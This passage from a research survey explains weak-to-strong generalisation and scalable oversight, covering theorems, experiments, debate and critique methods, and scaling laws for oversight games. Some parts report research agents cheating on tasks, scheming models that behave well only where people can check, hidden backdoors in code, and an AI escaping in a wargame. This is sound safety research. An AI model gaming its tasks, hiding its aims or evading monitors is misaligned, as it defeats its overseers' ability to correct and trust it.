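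Some seeds do produce better students, so part of the gain from selection is real. But the agents could find those students only because a server with the correct answers identified them. There would be no such server for a task that nobody can judge, so the agents would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and then use it on the others without being able to check whether it worked.

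In a follow-up study in August 2026, Anthropic had agents search for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, and this time used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the records of the agents' work for cheating. Opus 4.8 found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the check caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

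### Whether the methods work elsewhere

Because the agents could make unlimited submissions, results on tasks they had not worked on are more informative than the headline figure. The researchers tried two of the agents' best methods for judging chatbot replies on mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The first method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the best human-tuned result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on what the student could do before training, and this student was much weaker at judging programs.

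Luck with the original test set is unlikely to explain the mathematics result, which did not involve that test set. Still, the student and supervisor were the same two small models as before. The team also tried a method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own data and training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

The two accounts of the study differ about which method this trial tested. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective" method, the same description it gives the method that reached 0.94 on mathematics. The Decoder's news report, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, therefore said that the best method had failed at production scale. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues call it "one of" the top methods and identify it as one that estimates the probability that each label is right, with a PGR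 of 0.78. Their technical account is probably the correct one, because it is more specific and points to the method's description. If so, the method behind the 0.97 may never have been tried on a large model, and the failure is only indirect evidence against it.

The details of the method that they did try help to explain the disappointing result. It treats the weak label as evidence about the right answer instead of as the answer:

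1. The researchers ask the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better. They word the question in several ways and show the replies in both orders, then combine the results into a probability that reply A is better.
2. For each pair of replies, they record how confident the supervisor was, how much the strong model's opinion changed with the wording, and whether the two models agreed.
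3. From these records, the software estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each kind of pair. It has no correct labels to go by, so it looks for the error rates that would best explain the labels that the supervisor gave.
4. Bayes' rule combines the strong model's opinion with the supervisor's label, according to how reliable the supervisor seems to be on that pair.
5. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. Its improved opinions then replace those from the first step, and the software estimates the error rates and labels again. The whole cycle runs twice.

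Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 0.2 chance of being better, and the supervisor says A. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on such pairs, the probability that A really is better is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

The label is now more likely wrong than right, and the student learns to favour B. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the result is

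(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83

and the supervisor's view prevails. Where the confidence loss gives the student's opinion a fixed weight, this method gives it more weight where the supervisor seems less reliable.

That only helps if the strong model has a clear preference. If it gives A a 0.5 chance, the result for the 70% supervisor is 0.7, and the student learns from the original label uncorrected. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, this is roughly what happened with Sonnet 4. When they asked it for a one-letter choice between A and B on Anthropic's data, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they prompted it badly by not letting it reason before choosing, and that a better prompt might have produced stronger preferences. A strong model with a firm but mistaken preference could also make a good supervisor look unreliable, because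 the third step cannot determine which model is wrong when the two disagree.

The August study had more success with a large model, though it used a different kind of supervision. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training, and had Sonnet 5 design training data to improve that model's behaviour. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the early version's gap to a perfect score on the chosen safety tests, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise scores on existing tests, so it did not have to judge for itself whether the stronger model's answers were right.

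## When the student corrects its supervisor and when it copies the errors

Suppose two supervisors label thousands of computer programs as correct or faulty, and each mislabels 20% of them. The first makes its mistakes at random. The second mislabels every program that uses recursion (a function calling itself), and a fifth of the programs do. The two supervisors are equally accurate, but students trained on their labels would be very different.

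If the first supervisor labels 1,000 correct programs, it labels about 800 "correct" and 200 "faulty", and nothing in a program shows which label it will get. The student's best prediction for new labels of this kind is to give each program an 80% chance of being correct. When it has to choose one label, it chooses "correct" every time and is always right, so the supervisor's mistakes reduce its confidence but not its accuracy.

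The second supervisor's mistakes are systematic and can be predicted from whether a program uses recursion. A student that ignores recursion and gives the true answer an 80% chance each time has an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.50 against this supervisor's labels. A student that learns to reverse its answer for recursive programs can reduce this loss to nearly zero. Training therefore pushes the student to copy the supervisor's mistakes, which leaves it 80% accurate. More labels would make the student's estimates more reliable under the first supervisor, but would only make the mistaken pattern clearer under the second.

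This contrast depends partly on the student. If it trains on the same examples many times, it can memorise random mistakes too. If it could not recognise recursion, the second supervisor's mistakes would be effectively random for it and would largely average out.

### When disagreement is improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a precise version of this for models that predict numbers. They measure the distance d between two functions by taking the difference between their predictions on each input, squaring it and averaging the results. Under three conditions,

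d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

The last term is the misfit, the amount by which the student still disagrees with its supervisor after training. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least that amount if the class of functions the student can learn is convex and contains the true function, and if the student is the function in that class closest to the supervisor. A class is convex if mixing any two of its functions, in any proportion, gives another function in the class.

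As an illustration, suppose a taxi ride costs 10 euros per kilometre, and the student can learn any fixed price per kilometre but nothing more complicated. Three supervisors each give it prices for rides of one and two kilometres:

| Supervisor's prices (1 km, 2 km) | Supervisor's error | Closest price per km | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 18 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12, 24 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
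| 16, 22 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

No fixed price fits the first supervisor's mistakes, so the student cannot copy them and learns the true price. The second supervisor's mistakes fit a price of 12 euros per kilometre, which the student copies exactly. The third makes both kinds of mistake, and the student corrects only the first kind.

The proof treats each function as a point and the student's class as a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. The supervisor is a point outside the region, the truth is a point inside it, and the student is the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. Suppose the angle at the student between the lines to the supervisor and the truth were less than 90 degrees. Then a small step from the student towards the truth would reach a point closer to the supervisor. Because the region is convex, that point would also be inside it, so the student would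 not be the nearest point. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

None of the conditions holds exactly in practice. A real student cannot express the truth perfectly and learns from a limited number of labels. Charikar and colleagues add error terms to account for both, but the terms for limited data shrink so slowly that halving them takes 16 times as many examples. Convexity holds if developers train only the model's last layer, which forms a weighted sum of features the model already computes, but it generally fails if they train the whole network.

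The theorem also doesn't cover tasks whose answers are right or wrong rather than numerical. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to the cross-entropy loss used for such tasks. They also replaced the convex class with weighted averages of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks toward zero as the number of models grows.

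Charikar and colleagues tested their result by having small models supervise a larger one in predicting properties of molecules. The gain was close to the misfit. For one property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, they list results for eight supervisors. In all eight cases, the student's error was higher than the exact inequality allows, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of roughly 1.1 to 1.2. The formula still correctly predicted which of the eight students was best. But using it this way requires the supervisor's true error, which nobody knows for a task beyond every expert.

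When the researchers swapped the two models' roles, the student's disagreement with its supervisor measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same thing happened when they pre-trained an eight-layer network on too little data, because it learned worse features than the two-layer network supervising it. Disagreement is therefore a sign of improvement only if there is already reason to believe the student understands the task better than its supervisor.

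### What pre-training contributes

Language models get that understanding mainly from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied its effect in a mathematical model and in real language models.

In the mathematical model, the student has to find the single direction, in a space with very many dimensions, that determines the right answer. A random starting direction is almost unrelated to the right one, with a typical correlation of about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Yao and colleagues chose tasks on which training gets almost no signal from such a start, so the student fails even with correct labels. They represent pre-training with a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the data varies most. If this direction is close enough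 to the right one, training on weak labels moves the student closer still, until the supervisor's bias stops its progress.

The proof covers only starting points within about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, depending on the network's design, although simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. It bounds the student's distance from the truth but doesn't compare it with the supervisor's, so it guarantees that the student does better only if the supervisor's distance exceeds that bound.

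The researchers tested language models using checkpoints (copies saved during pre-training), 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Each checkpoint learned from a supervisor with about a billion parameters to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Later checkpoints did better, until performance levelled off and fluctuated. This plateau fits the idea that the supervisor's errors limit how much the student can improve.

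Checkpoints tended to make better students when a simple linear classifier could read the right answer from them more reliably. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, how well the classifier could do this explained about 90% of the variation in student performance. Some of that relationship is unsurprising, because the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of each checkpoint, so the student could use little that a linear classifier could not read.

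Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how a student with many abilities brings out the one its supervisor is teaching. They modelled the student as a two-layer network whose pre-training has narrowed each task to a small set of s dimensions without identifying the exact direction. They proved that training on a specialised supervisor's labels can find that direction, and that the number of examples needed grows as s^1.5. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 100 dimensions would take about 1,000 examples, however many dimensions the full space has. The student also keeps its other abilities if enough of its neurons serve them.

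This explains how weak labels can select knowledge a student already has, but not how the student overtakes its supervisor on the task being taught. The supervisor must already be nearly right about that task, and the student is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the supervisor. Awano and Suzuki also show that ordinary fine-tuning with correct answers can damage similar abilities. Their comparison of weak and correct labels also changes the training examples and how the labels are processed, so it is not evidence that weak labels are better. Their experiments used only synthetic data.

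### Learning the supervisor too well

EleutherAI had Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B, a model with about 16 times as many parameters. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. EleutherAI points out that this depends on the student not learning its training task too well, since a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would copy every error. Burns and colleagues had found that some students improved at first and then lost accuracy as they overfitted to the supervisor.

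Here, a student overfits when it learns its supervisor's habits so well that it repeats the supervisor's mistakes on new questions. Overfitting usually means memorising individual training examples, and the usual safeguard is to stop training when performance on a separate set of examples stops improving. EleutherAI did this, but the supervisor had labelled the separate set too. That check can detect memorised labels, but a student that has learned the supervisor's systematic errors will score better on it.

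EleutherAI compares the student's learning to weighing evidence against a prior belief. The labels fit the supervisor's flawed rule better than the truth, but pre-training initially makes the truth more plausible to the student. Suppose the odds start at a million to one in favour of the truth, and any label has a 10% chance of being a slip. Each label that fits only the flawed rule multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.1, or nine, so seven such labels are enough to overturn the student's initial preference. Neural networks do not follow this arithmetic exactly, but it shows why prior knowledge may only delay the copying. In a long simulation by Yao and colleagues, students that had overtaken the supervisor slowly drifted back towards its level.

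EleutherAI tried several ways to strengthen the student's own view, with mostly negative results. Two rounds of relabelling the data with the student's answers and training a fresh copy brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI also built a simple classifier from the student's internal activity and removed the 10% of examples on which it disagreed most with the supervisor, but this brought no consistent improvement either. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement could have been due to chance. These results may not hold for larger models, for which Burns and colleagues had found the confidence loss more useful.

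### When the cases change

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, by Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), reports that when supervisors label cases that differ from those they learned on, plain training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. It gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors and outperformed other methods by over 30% on unfamiliar data. But if all the supervisors made the same mistake, changing their weights could not remove it.

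*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a kind of shift that involves spurious correlations, which hold in most of the data but do not determine the answer. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may use the background to tell them apart and then misclassify a cow in a desert. Pictures that break the pattern form a minority group.

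Let ℓ be the minority's share of the data on which the supervisor trained, u its share of the data the supervisor labels for the student, and t its share of the test data. In the simplest case, the student and supervisor represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of labels. Apart from a common factor, their errors are

Supervisor: p + (t − ℓ)² × M

Student: 1 + (u − ℓ)² × M

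Here p, which is at least 2, reflects how complicated the supervisor's representation of the background is, and M reflects how different the two groups look. Suppose p is 2, M is 20, ℓ is 0.4 and t is 0.5. The supervisor's error is then 2.2. If the student's data has the same mix as the supervisor's, so that u is also 0.4, the student's error is 1. If u is only 0.1, the student's error is 2.8, and it does worse than its supervisor however many labels it gets.

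The mix matters because this student cannot reproduce how the supervisor's mistakes vary with the background. It learns the average of those mistakes over the pictures it sees, and that average is smallest when the mix matches the supervisor's training data.

Experiments on four sets of photographs, with up to ten pairs of models on each, followed the same pattern. Students gained more from a more balanced set of pictures when their supervisor had trained on balanced data, but when it had trained on skewed data, they gained most from similarly skewed pictures. Collecting more unusual cases to make a student fairer could therefore make it less accurate if a biased supervisor labels them.

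Liu and colleagues improved the results by training the student a second time, using only the pictures about which it was most confident. They also used a loss that caps the penalty for disagreeing with a label. When the student gives a label a 1% chance, the penalty is 4.6 under ordinary cross-entropy but 1.8 under one version of the capped loss, which never exceeds 2. Accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, with average relative improvements of 4% to 12% across the four sets. When the supervisor was biased, choosing the confident cases tended to remove minority pictures, so part of the improvement came from leaving out the cases the supervisor was least able to label.

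### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A student can also make mistakes of its own that its supervisor is in no position to correct. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for these in pairs of replies for which people's preferences were known. They counted a student's error as a blind-spot error if the student gave the right reply less than a 25% chance while the supervisor gave it between 25% and 75%. They compared four combinations of training methods on two datasets, using only models from the Llama family. The figures are the share of each student's errors that fell in a blind spot:

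| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

With the same supervisor, reinforcement learning produced more of these errors than fine-tuning, but the worst combination differed between datasets. The supervisor's training therefore seems to matter too, perhaps because it changes which cases the supervisor is unsure about.

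Blind-spot errors were most common where the student's confidence varied most across cases. The rank correlation was 0.93 over the eight results, and 0.89 without the most extreme one. Osooli and colleagues suggest using this spread as an early warning, though they call the evidence exploratory. The link is partly built into the definition, since a student whose confidence always stays near 50% cannot make a confident error. The researchers call these errors "deception", but the measure does not test for intent. It excludes errors that the supervisor also makes confidently, which are the ones a student is most likely to copy.

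### Models that make the same mistakes

A student is more likely to correct a mistake that it would not have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. Goel and colleagues' measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

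CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its stated probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that give the right answer the same average probabilities as these two do. Suppose each model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree on the right option with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and on a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, which adds up to about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

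The researchers then trained strong students on weak labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The more similar a student was to its supervisor, the less it gained (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Similarity therefore seems to matter apart from the accuracy gap, but much less than it first appeared to.

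Students may also learn things from their supervisors that they could not have drawn from their own knowledge. Goel and colleagues found that students trained on weak labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. Some of that may be chance variation between training runs, but if the rest came from the supervisor, the strong ceiling used to calculate PGR is not a true upper limit. When the supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, the students were right 71.9% of the time, so they did not repeat most of the supervisor's mistakes on questions within their ability.

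Shared mistakes also affect models that judge other models, because a judge is likely to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

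Using a model from a different company may not be enough to avoid this. Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. These models were from early 2025 or before, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. The results are also correlations. To show that similarity itself causes the bias or the smaller gains, researchers would need to make two models less alike without making either less capable.

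### What this means for human supervisors

People's mistakes often follow patterns, such as a preference for programs that look tidy. A student may know those patterns before it trains on people's labels, because textbooks warn about common misunderstandings and psychologists describe biases. This is one reason to take seriously the warning by Burns and colleagues that future models might copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 could copy a smaller model's. In the earlier calculation, seven labels overturned odds of a million to one in favour of "the truth" over "what a person would say" as the explanation of the labels. If pre-training had made those odds only ten to one, two labels would have been enough.

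The same knowledge could help a student correct people, since a model that can describe a bias may also be able to recognise it in a label. But ordinary training doesn't reward the student for making such corrections. Models' own mistakes may also become more like people's. Goel and colleagues cite some early evidence from 2021, when image classifiers trained on more data made errors more similar to human ones. If the same happens to the student, it will be able to correct fewer human mistakes from its own knowledge.

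None of these experiments measures how large the effect would be with human supervisors. EleutherAI concludes that even when a student seems to have learned the right thing, someone has to check this against a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. The student's agreement with its evaluators is not such a signal, because a student that had learned all their mistakes would agree with them most.

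## Using better verdicts and better generalisation together

Giving evaluators a critic or a debate is meant to correct the labels, while a method such as the confidence loss leaves the labels unchanged and is meant to change what the student learns from them. A developer can do both because they act at different stages.

How well better verdicts and better generalisation combine depends on which mistakes the assistance removes. Suppose unaided evaluators mislabel 25 of every 100 programs, 15 through random slips and 10 because they all trust tidy code. An ideal student model trained on their labels would average out every slip but copy every shared mistake. Suppose one assistant explains the faults in tidy code but doesn't prevent slips, while another prevents all the slips but makes five mistakes of its own, which every evaluator accepts.

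| Help for evaluators | Random slips | Shared mistakes | Label accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 75% | 90% |
| Explains faults in tidy code | 15 | 2 | 83% | 98% |
| Prevents slips, adds its own mistakes | 0 | 15 | 85% | 85% |

The assistant that prevents slips produces the most accurate labels, but the student trained on those labels performs worst. This could happen in practice, since Bowman and colleagues' participants seem to have accepted some of the same false claims from one assistant.

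*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for tasks with numerical answers. In the simplest case, the student's error is the error it would make with correct labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can reproduce. In one example, two supervisors have the same average error of 5, but one leaves the student with an error of 3 and the other with an error of 6. The proof covers students that learn linearly, such as a single trained layer on top of a fixed model. Even so, it suggests that a developer should judge an assistant partly by how well students trained on its labels perform.

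The two approaches also differ in what they require:

| | Helping the evaluator | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The label | What the student learns from the label |
| What has to be true | With help, evaluators can tell right answers from wrong ones | The student already has the knowledge and does not simply learn the supervisor's mistakes |
| Cost of each label | The evaluator's time, plus computation for the critique or debate | No more than an ordinary label, though training may cost more |
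| Evidence of failure | Experts find that assisted evaluators approve wrong answers | Correct answers show that the student repeats its supervisor's mistakes |

Assistance can take a lot of time and achieve little. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on each question and did no better than the model they were checking. But an assisted verdict at least comes with evidence that people can inspect, such as a quotation or a test that makes a program fail. There may be no such evidence when a student model generalises to a new kind of case.

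### The case for combining them

*Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Radhakrishnan, Shlegeris and colleagues, December 2023) appeared soon after OpenAI published its first weak-to-strong experiments. It argued that researchers should treat the two approaches as one research direction, mix their methods freely, and compare any method that uses only one approach with methods that use the other.

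They gave a practical reason why this had not happened. A weak model must be able to follow instructions before it can judge a debate or use a critique, but weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the weak model is much less capable than the strong one. OpenAI's smallest supervisors, roughly at the level of GPT-2, were far too weak to be used for scalable oversight.

In one proposed combination, a person compares two answers. They can ask the model to criticise both before picking one and recording how confident they are. The developer trains a reward model only on the confident choices, or on all of them with a loss that encourages confident predictions. In another, a person splits up a task and gives the parts to a weak model. The developer then trains a stronger model to imitate this team, adding random errors to the team's labels and hoping the stronger model will learn something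 more reliable than how to imitate the team.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike (2023), one of the researchers behind the OpenAI experiments, suggested using scalable oversight wherever people can judge the work with help, and relying on generalisation elsewhere. Generalisation would cover tasks where checking an answer is as hard as producing it, cases unlike those in training, and tasks with very few labels. For example, people with an assistant might judge advice about common illnesses, and the student would have to extend what it learned to rare illnesses.

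He also made what he called an educated guess at how far such combinations could reach. His target was a model with up to 10,000 times the effective training computation of a human-level model. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10. Checking work is often easier than doing it, which might cover another factor of 10 to 100. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100. These factors multiply only if each method still works when combined with the others.

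A developer who follows this plan has to know which cases people have judged well. Lang and colleagues dealt with a related problem by training the student to recognise questions it could answer itself. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct labels to train a network that predicts from the weak model's internal activity whether that model's label is right. Students trained only on the trusted labels did nearly as well as students trained on correct ones. The claim that this carries over to new data covers only changes within the same field.

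Keeping only trustworthy labels can also remove the difficult questions. According to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), simply filtering out wrong labels can leave poorer questions and a student that does worse on hard ones. The paper's method improves the questions as well as the labels, and on some models it recovered the whole performance gap in mathematics. People will probably be most reliable on easy cases, so Leike's division of labour has the same problem.

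### The part nobody can check

Leike himself disliked relying on generalisation where nobody can judge the result, which he called a "leap of faith". Although a developer might have good results on other tasks and could perhaps check a few cases at great expense, a very capable model would probably detect when the developer could no longer check its work. Leike thought that would be a natural point for the model to turn on its developers.

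The difficulty does not depend on a disloyal model. Li and Cai give an example in which every case consists of three coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to 1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. If error is the average squared difference from the truth, it equals the sum of the squared coefficients that remain after subtracting the true answer:

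| True answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 |

Training makes the answers worse in the top row and better in the bottom row, but the supervisor's labels, the student's predictions and the disagreement between them are the same in both. Without any correct answers, a developer could not tell which row applied, no matter how much data they collected.

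A few correct answers can be enough to decide how far to trust each of several supervisors. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how complex the student is. This is encouraging for tasks where experts can still provide some answers, but it does not help with tasks that no expert can do.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest a way to rely less on this kind of generalisation. They point out that the tasks people can judge are not always easier than the tasks they can't. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as making advanced AI safe, but people have worked on cryptography for longer and know more about how to judge it. A developer could therefore train a model on difficult work that people judge well and hope that the training carries over to equally difficult work in another field. They think this is probably easier than generalising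 from easy tasks to hard ones, though they present this as an intuition. A model secretly pursuing its own aims could still recognise the fields that people can check and behave well only there.

To test a method against such a model, they propose that one team prepare copies of the strong model that try to undermine the method, and another team show that the method still works on them. This test may be too harsh on weak-to-strong methods that examine a model's internal activity, because the attacking team could change that activity in ways a real model could not. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not see how anyone could become very confident that weak-to-strong training works on scheming models. A commenter on their post expected that no weak-to-strong method could pass such a test, but that some forms of scalable oversight could.

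Leike's alternative was to use each approach to check the other. A developer could train a model using scalable oversight, then use a reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods to check the first model's work for problems. People would know where to investigate if the two disagreed, but agreement wouldn't prove the work was right, because both might have learned the same mistake from the same human labels.

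### Debates that help a small model label

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) combined the two approaches, using Qwen-7B as the weak supervisor and Qwen-14B as the strong student. They took up to 20,000 examples from each of four datasets and turned each one into a yes-or-no question.

1. Two copies of the 14-billion-parameter model debate each question. One argues that the proposed answer is right, the other attacks it, and the first replies.
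2. The researchers fine-tune the smaller model on half of the questions, with the debates attached and correct labels as targets. They do this four times, using new debates each time.
3. The four supervisors label the other half of the questions, and the researchers average their predictions.
4. The larger model trains on the averaged labels.

The strong model therefore supplies arguments to the supervisor that will later label its training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGR in brackets:

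| Model | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor without debates | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, plain training | 91.5 (0.44) | 88.0 (0.51) | 88.2 (0.30) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| Student, one supervisor with debates | 91.7 (0.50) | 88.2 (0.56) | 88.4 (0.39) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| Student, four supervisors sharing debates | 91.8 (0.53) | 88.3 (0.59) | 88.4 (0.39) | 49.7 (0.45) |
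| Student, four supervisors with different debates | 92.6 (0.76) | 88.7 (0.69) | 88.8 (0.57) | 50.2 (0.70) |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

The full method did best on every dataset, but the gaps between supervisor and ceiling are only 2.0 to 3.9 points, so PGR exaggerates small differences. The clearest example is Anthropic HH, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, where guessing would score 50% and even the ceiling model reached only 50.8%. The PGR of 0.70 there corresponds to a difference of 1.4 points between models that had learned almost nothing.

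On the other three datasets, debates with a single supervisor added 0.2 points to plain training. Most of the gain appeared when each of the four supervisors had its own debates. This fits the idea that varied supervisors make fewer shared mistakes, but the study does not report results for four supervisors without debates, so it is unclear how much the arguments contributed. PGR also uses the supervisor without debates as its baseline, so it does not separate the improvement in the labels from whatever the student adds.

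The method takes a lot of compute, since each label depends on twelve speeches by the larger model. Extending debates beyond three turns lowered accuracy, apparently because Qwen-14B handled long transcripts badly.

### Critiques without a verdict

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, ask less of the weak model. It doesn't have to solve the task or decide whether an answer is right. It only suggests how the strong model might revise its answer, for instance by checking a condition or an extreme case. Training then repeats this procedure:

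1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model writes a critique of each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer in the light of its critique.
4. The software keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check rates the critique as relevant and useful.
5. For each critique it keeps, the software goes through the original answer word by word. It compares the strong model's predictions without the critique to those of a fixed copy that can read the critique, and trains the model to bring its predictions closer to the copy's.
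6. The updated model writes new answers, and the process starts again. Earlier critiques stay in the training set.

At each word, the quantity that training reduces is

Σ p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) )

Here w is a possible next word, p(w) is its probability without the critique, and q(w) is its probability with the critique. Suppose the model would continue an answer with "therefore" 80% of the time and "unless" 20% of the time, but a critique about a missing exception changes these to 40% and 60%. The quantity is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. It falls to zero when the model makes the same predictions with and without the critique.

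The fourth step filters using correct answers, so it would not work on a task whose answers nobody knows, although Jin and colleagues present the method as suited to tasks without reliable labels. A developer who has the answers could instead reward the model directly for correct answers. The training results do not compare the method with that approach, or with training a student on the weak model's own labels.

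Without any training, critiques raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest GPQA questions from 50.5% to 52.0%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. But the strong model also got a second attempt, and it was never tested on revising its work without a critique. Some IFEval results suggest that the second attempt matters. When the model had 16 attempts at each instruction, at least one was correct 77.8% of the time without critiques and 90.8% with them. The researchers then reused a single critique for all 16 attempts, where possible choosing one that had led the model to spoil a correct answer, and the figure was still 88.0%. On GPQA, the same test removed the whole benefit, so the content of the critique mattered more there.

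Training raised the IFEval score from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions from GPQA, a smaller model rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, a gain of only about five questions, then fell to 39.3% by the end.

### Measuring the gap between overseer and model

Both combined methods used models that were fairly close in ability. To estimate what happens as the gap widens, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They scored both sides with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent H, then

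probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Each model has two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they used as a measure of general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off when more ability no longer helped.

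| Game | Overseer's task | Whose rating rose with general ability | Estimated success, model 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find a hidden enemy | Both, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses the right side | Mainly the judge's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour added to a program | Both, the opponent's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | Mainly the overseer's | 9.4% |

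Debate's 51.7% success rate is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. Elasky and colleagues note that this was the highest rate of any game, but random players almost never win the others. The Backdoor Code result is less alarming than it looks, because although stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, those backdoors were no harder to spot.

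These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Suppose ratings on both sides rise one point for every point of general ability, and the final model is 1,000 points stronger than the first overseer. If the overseer has an advantage of a points against a model of equal ability, the chance that a chain of n equal steps succeeds is

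[ 1 / (1 + 10^((1000/n − a)/400)) ]ⁿ

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 600 points | 9% | 62% |
| 300 points | 1.7% | 11% |
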